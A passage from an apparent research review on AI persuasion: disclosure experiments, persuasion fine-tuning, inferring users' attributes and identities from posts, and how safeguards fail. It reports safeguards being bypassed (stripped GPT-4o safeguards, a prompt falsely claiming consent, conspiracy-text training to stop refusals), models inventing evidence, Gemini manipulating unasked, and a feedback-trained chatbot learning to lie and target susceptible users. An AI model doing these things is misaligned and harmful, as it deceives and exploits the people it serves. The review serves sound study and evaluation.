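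The largest number measures how persuasive the chatbot seemed. Opinions moved much less, and the estimate of that change combines conversations from before and after the researchers revealed the sensing. People moved at least one step towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

Even the smaller effect, 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, would be large if it held up. It is equivalent to about 9.5 points out of 100, while personal data added only 0.43 points in the Levers experiments. But the interval runs from about 1 to 18 points, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size.

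It is also unclear whether the signals made the model more persuasive. When the researchers switched off the sensing, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state. In a preliminary test, judges almost always saw the model adapt to emotions when it had both the data and the instruction, but rarely when it had only one of them. So the model did respond to the data, but it might have been just as persuasive with someone else's heart rate. Adding a group whose model received another person's signals would test this, and studies of written messages include mismatched messages for the same reason.

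The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation, that the model asked fewer questions and asserted more when it had the signals. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark with the signals, compared with 92% without them. Questions had also worked poorly for GPT-4 in Argyle and colleagues' experiments, so a prompt that only discouraged questions might have produced some of the same gain.

People gave lower ratings for persuasiveness after they learned about the sensing, but the average shift in their opinions did not measurably change. These results do not establish that disclosure made people more critical of the chatbot without protecting them from it. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could explain the lower ratings, and 24 people are too few to rule out a moderate change in persuasion.

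### An AI label compared with a statement of intent

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested disclosure with far more people and assigned it at random. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a GPT-5.6 model about one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive in the Levers experiments, and they gave the chatbot the same instruction to supply information. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only what people saw around the chat window varied.

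| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the content as AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, even though 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. They already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. At least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, said they had talked to an AI.

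Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw this disclosure argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot as colder. They also thought worse of the campaign behind it and favored stronger penalties for that campaign. They wrote slightly more messages than the group that saw no disclosure, so they had not just stopped listening.

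Everyone in the experiment had read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even the group without a disclosure had reason to expect one-sided arguments. Besides revealing the persuasive goal, the fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal that goal. Reading that a chatbot was told to hide its purpose would make most people suspicious, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that suspicion from the effect of knowing the purpose.

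The result is awkward for Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI and took effect on 2 August 2026, two days after the experiment ended. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots. Those rules require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data for targeting, explain the main criteria.

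Labeling AI accounts might matter more on a forum like r/ChangeMyView, where most users took them for people, but it might not make the arguments less convincing to anyone who kept reading. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant argued with a language model, but the researchers told some of them that they were talking to another participant. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change an AI's mind. Salvi and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their debates but couldn't establish its cause. Tomaino's topics were mild, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite earlier work that found no difference.

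A statement of intent has to come from the persuader, and nobody running a covert campaign would provide one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested an approach that doesn't depend on the persuader's honesty, a warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with an interval of 37% to 59%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference, and people's general trust in AI did not fall significantly. A school or a browser could give such a warning, but participants read this one just before the conversation, and it may work less well on someone who saw it a month earlier.

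These results also bear on Kalla's experiment. If people resist more when they know a chatbot's aim, hiding the aim should make each argument more effective. Yet the stealth chatbot had only a tenth of the effect of the open one, so resistance is an unlikely explanation. More likely, the stealth chatbot had too few chances to make its case, or its arguments were too brief to matter.

### Whether laboratory effects carry over

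Most experiments on AI persuasion guarantee that participants see the AI's messages. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this "enforced exposure", and several writers think it makes chatbots look more dangerous than they are. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably doesn't yet persuade people better than professionals do in the real world, but that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking.

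Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending but did badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a sizable real audience, and many had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

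The election results are weak evidence because they concern advertisements made with AI, while the experiments that worry people mostly involve conversations. Republicans might also have lost by more without the spending, and a poll error of four points could easily hide a persuasive effect of half a point. The influence operations are better evidence that AI doesn't create an audience by itself, but they include only the ones OpenAI caught, and the first report dates from 2024. The Zurich accounts are a partial counterexample because they earned deltas from real users for months, though on a forum that already had an audience.

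Tadepalli gives figures from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. If the campaign texted 100,000 people, 170 to 340 would stay that long. If they shifted as much as people did after Kalla's open conversation, by 21 percentage points, about 36 to 71 of them would change their answer. If a brief exchange worked just as well on all 1,700 who replied, 357 would change their answer, or about one in 280 of the people texted. Votes are probably harder to change than answers to a policy question, so even these figures may be too high.

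None of this refutes the laboratory findings. Kalla's own experiment found a large shift from one open conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded elite debaters. Tadepalli reports that in experiments before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters several times as much as typical political advertisements do. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that getting people to engage with a chatbot at all is difficult, but that campaigns will increasingly use them.

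The disagreement is mostly about how often people will have such conversations. Campaigns have to interrupt someone to start one, while the company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention. Someone who asks that chatbot which party has the better housing policy has started the conversation voluntarily, and nobody has to persuade them to stay. Simon's and Tadepalli's arguments about attention are not very reassuring in that case. Kalla's stealth result is somewhat reassuring, but only for people who rarely ask such questions.

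Personal data might also be more useful for starting conversations than for persuading people once they reply. A campaign could use it to choose whom to text and which opening line would get a reply. Raising the reply rate from 1.7% to 3.4% would double the number of people its chatbot could try to persuade, even if the data did not make the chatbot's arguments more persuasive. The Levers experiments could not have detected this benefit, because the researchers paid everyone to reply.

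## What it takes to turn a general-purpose model on one person

Most of the models in these experiments are general-purpose models that people also use to write emails and fix code. To use one to persuade a particular person, the researchers added some combination of four things: facts about the person, an instruction to persuade, a way of choosing among drafts, and a channel for reaching the person. Some also trained the model further. The table below omits the instruction to persuade because nearly all of the systems had an explicit one.

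| Experiment | Facts about the person | Choosing among drafts | Extra training | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine survey answers | No | No | Paid participants |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six survey answers | No | No | Paid participants |
| Levers, prompt only | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | No | No | Paid participants |
| Levers, reward model | The same | Best of 12 or 20 | Reward model, sometimes the chatbot too | Paid participants |
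| Dalmiere and colleagues, trained models | Six attributes and a personal value | No | One to three stages | Paid participants |
| Zurich, Personalization | Five inferred attributes | Best of 16 | No | Reddit accounts |
| Zurich, Community Aligned | None | Best of 16 | On comments that won deltas | Reddit accounts |

Telling the model to be persuasive costs almost nothing and probably matters most. In the Levers experiments, a simple instruction to do so had nearly 20 times the effect of adding personal data. Choosing among drafts takes more computation but no special skill. Each Zurich reply needed at least 31 requests to a model, 16 to write the drafts and 15 to compare them in a knockout, which is a modest expense for one comment.

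A way to reach the person is harder to get. Most of the researchers paid for an audience. The Zurich team had to find its own on Reddit, which soon hid the comments from most of the team's accounts.

### Whether extra training helps

A general-purpose model can be persuasive without extra training. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, the Zurich team's fine-tuned model earned deltas only about half as often as the unmodified ones, though the training may not have caused that gap.

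Dalmiere and colleagues tested training more directly in an October 2026 study. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a good home computer, that another developer had altered to refuse fewer requests. They trained it first on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, then on persuasive arguments from a dataset Anthropic had published. Finally, they paired arguments for the same claim and trained the model to favor the one that had changed readers' minds more.

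They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read either neutral texts or texts by one of four models, on ten political issues.

| Source of the texts | Participants | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same, plus persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same, plus preference training | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

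Training on persuasive arguments made the model's texts about three quarters more effective, a standardized difference of 0.30 (P = 0.006). The gain was largest among people who initially agreed least. The last stage added only 0.03, but the group sizes imply an interval of about −0.18 to 0.24, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Dalmiere and colleagues included the conspiracy stage because the altered Llama still refused when told to make a text more persuasive. The study had no group whose model skipped that stage, so the gain of 0.30 is an improvement on a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy blog. A good general-purpose model might gain less. In the Levers experiments, fine-tuning on successful conversations had no detectable benefit, but selecting replies with a reward model helped. All of Dalmiere and colleagues' model-written texts were personalized,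 so their experiment can't show whether training makes a model better at using personal data.

### Guessing attributes from posts

Nearly all the experimenters asked participants for their personal attributes, but someone who wants to persuade a stranger online usually has to infer them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could do this without special training. In one example, a commenter mentioned getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

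The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labeled eight attributes by hand, using search engines for difficult cases. They gave each user's comments to a model and asked for its three best guesses for each attribute. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses did 95.2% of the time.

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
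|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a human reader when the comments contained enough clues for the human to make a guess. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, and the researchers could assign only 1,184 of them, or 28%. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal these attributes. GPT-4's accuracy on everything a persuader might want to know about a random user would be lower.

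Deleting the obvious clues from a person's writing only partly protects their privacy. When Staab and colleagues used commercial software to remove place names, dates, ages and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy at guessing location fell from about 86% to 55%. It could often still infer location from local slang and habits, which the software didn't recognize as personal information.

Politics was not among the eight attributes, but Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested it in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They had GPT-4o guess whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats from up to 100 of their recent comments, about as much text as the Zurich team's profiler used. The model made a separate guess for each forum a person had posted in and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The final guess was the majority vote among the most confident ones.

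GPT-4o's guesses were poor when based on comments from a single non-political forum, with an F1 score of 0.61. With two equal groups, F1 is close to the share of correct answers, so random guessing would score 0.5. Taking a vote among the guesses from different forums raised the score to 0.80, and political comments gave 0.83. Comments about religion and economics were more useful than those about sports or music, but even mentions of Taylor Swift or Tesla helped.

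Lee and colleagues chose Reddit users who were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum, and who were therefore probably much easier to classify than the average user. Scores were lower on Debate.org, where people had stated their own party, at 0.69 for non-political arguments and 0.75 for political ones. Neither test included independents or people who didn't care about politics.

With these results, it is possible to make a rough guess at how good the Zurich profiles were. Suppose that errors about sex, location, age and politics are unrelated, and that the figures from both studies apply. The chance of getting all four right is

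0.978 × 0.862 × 0.783 × 0.83 ≈ 55%,

so nearly half the profiles would contain at least one mistake, even before counting ethnicity. Newer models are probably better at this, but many of the forum's users will also have left fewer clues than the people in these studies. An error in one attribute doesn't necessarily spoil a reply, since an argument about teachers' pay may not depend on the reader's age.

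A longer history allows a much fuller profile. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) divided the work among four copies of a model with different roles. One plans the next step, another downloads posts in batches of ten, a third extracts personal details, and the last checks the growing profile for contradictions. They ran the system with GPT-4 on 250 Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments. It found about 86 attributes per user, including health conditions and relationships. It took one man's worry about fitting into a small sports car as a hint about his height.

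Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of these inferences against the posts and agreed with every one that the system had given a confidence score of 4 or 5. They did not ask the users, so if someone had lied about their job on Reddit, an inference that repeated the lie could still count as correct.

Personality is harder to infer than demographics. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that even small models could detect gender and age in Reddit comments, while signs of personality were subtler and depended more on the topic. Teeny and Matz consider psychological traits the best basis for personalization, but a stranger would find those traits the hardest to learn.

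An inferred profile can also be used to find someone's name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen and Carlini (2026) built an agent with internet access that identified pseudonymous users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with few false matches. The agent did work that would take a human investigator hours. A name could help a campaign more than a few more attributes would, because it can lead to a voter record, an employer or an email address, and so give the campaign a way to contact the person.

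### What stops a model from complying

Models rarely refused to profile people in 2023. In Staab and colleagues' tests, Google's models refused most often, at 10.7% of requests, and many of those refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence. Prompt writers can also lie to a model. 404 Media reported that the Zurich researchers' prompts falsely told the model that participants had consented.

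Refusing to persuade is a separate safeguard, and it varies greatly between models. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, described it in their own words and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory. The chatbot received the person's description and position, so it could respond to their doubts without knowing their demographics.

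The researchers first used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. It raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. In the second experiment, they found that removing the safeguards had hardly been necessary. The ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points.

The fourth experiment compared newer models with their standard safeguards. The prompt gave them permission to invent evidence.

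| Model told to promote a theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and people ended up believing the theory less. Among the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims was at least as persuasive as the others. That fits the Levers experiments, where telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

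GPT-5.2 shows that a company can build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories. Such refusals offer little protection if the persuader can choose a different model, and they may not extend to ordinary politics. Later models in the same series, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, argued for policies as instructed in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. A safeguard against falsehood doesn't stop anyone from aiming true but one-sided arguments at a person, which is what most campaigns would want to do anyway.

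In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.55, but it remained about as effective at arguing against them. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

The researchers think the effect shrank largely because the model stopped complying. In 14.8% of conversations, it didn't argue for the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. Their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered about as much. In the conversations where the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of its previous effect, or about

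0.64 × 11.9 ≈ 7.6 points.

That alone accounts for 4.3 points of the 7.4-point drop, although the exact split depends on the order in which one does the calculation.

This model still increased belief in theories that were nearly all false. It used true but selective facts, a tactic known as paltering, which fact-checkers can't catch by checking one claim at a time. Whoever writes the prompt also has to choose to include the instruction. A company could put it in every conversation on its own website, but a propagandist running an open model would leave it out.

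Costello and colleagues also deceived people, but protected them better than the Zurich team protected its subjects. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had agreed to a study in which some information might be inaccurate. Afterwards, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the chatbot might have misled them, and had them talk to a second chatbot that corrected the false claims. In the first two experiments, this left them believing the theory less than they had at the start.

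The experiments also hint at which facts about a person are worth knowing. The researchers used software to look for characteristics that predicted how far people moved. Trust in AI was the best predictor, and people who used AI often were harder to move. Age, race, religiosity and political views had no reliable connection with susceptibility. Most of the attributes in a typical profile would therefore be little help to a persuader looking for easy targets. They could still help it choose an argument, but this analysis didn't test that.

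### Directed and unprompted targeting

In all of these experiments, a person chose the target and told the model what to argue. The experiments show that people can easily direct a persuasive model at an individual, but not that a model would pick out a vulnerable person and try to influence them unasked.

Akbulut and colleagues came a little closer by separating the goal from the tactics. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one group, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, and 30.3% of its replies on policy questions contained at least one. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone, and 8.8% of its replies still contained one. The model used some manipulation without being told to, but only while pursuing a goal it had been given. The extra manipulation in the first group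 didn't make the model significantly more persuasive on policy.

Training can produce targeting that nobody requested. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users and was then trained to make well-rated replies more likely. It soon learned harmful ways to get good ratings, such as telling users that a failed flight booking had gone through.

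The most important result is that a simulated therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in susceptible users while treating everyone else properly, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. Most users gave high ratings to responsible advice, but the susceptible minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging habits such as drug use. Background text hinted at each user's character, for instance that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot still learned to target the susceptible users when the text didn't describe them as gullible, as long as something else set them apart.

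The arithmetic explains why such a small group is enough. If p is the share of susceptible users,

average rating = p × rating from susceptible users + (1 − p) × rating from everyone else.

A chatbot that treats everyone the same has to choose between the groups, and when p is 0.02, it does better by giving responsible advice. But a chatbot that can tell the groups apart can raise the first term without lowering the second, however small p is. This is ordinary personalization, and the harm comes from what the ratings reward.

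Williams and colleagues tried adding examples of safe behavior to the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of traveling instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in the chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible, because such tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the bad behavior.

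The study's weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harmful advice and gave the chatbot clues about who they were. They argue that a few real users probably rate chatbots this way, which seems likely. It is much less certain that a company's training would pick up such a faint signal among millions of ordinary ratings. The models were small too, although harmful behavior also appeared in larger ones of up to 27 billion parameters.

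Later work supports parts of this result but doesn't reproduce the targeting. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful. These models competed for whole audiences and did not single out susceptible individuals.

The known problems with real products are cruder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions. Users had often given these to friendly goodbyes, so the most heavily trained version began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This habit evidently depended little on who the user was.

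Some developers have noticed the danger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a chatbot already in public use, reports that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The chatbot's developers chose not to train the model directly on predicted ratings and used the predictions only to help rank drafts. This should weaken the incentive to exploit users but doesn't remove it, because a flattering draft can still rank first.

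Companion apps provide the most worrying evidence from products. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that they frequently send emotionally manipulative messages when someone tries to leave, and that these messages keep people talking longer. Developers might have instructed the apps to do this, or the apps might have learned it from engagement data or from fictional relationships in their training text. The messages alone aren't enough to tell which. An app doesn't need a personal profile to exploit a goodbye, since any user might say one.

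A company could test its chatbot for the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced. It would give the chatbot pairs of users who ask for the same advice and differ only in one trait, such as how dependent they seem. The researchers used such a pair to show how differently their chatbot treated the two groups. This test would be especially useful for chatbots that remember past conversations, since they may already have the clues that the researchers had to supply.
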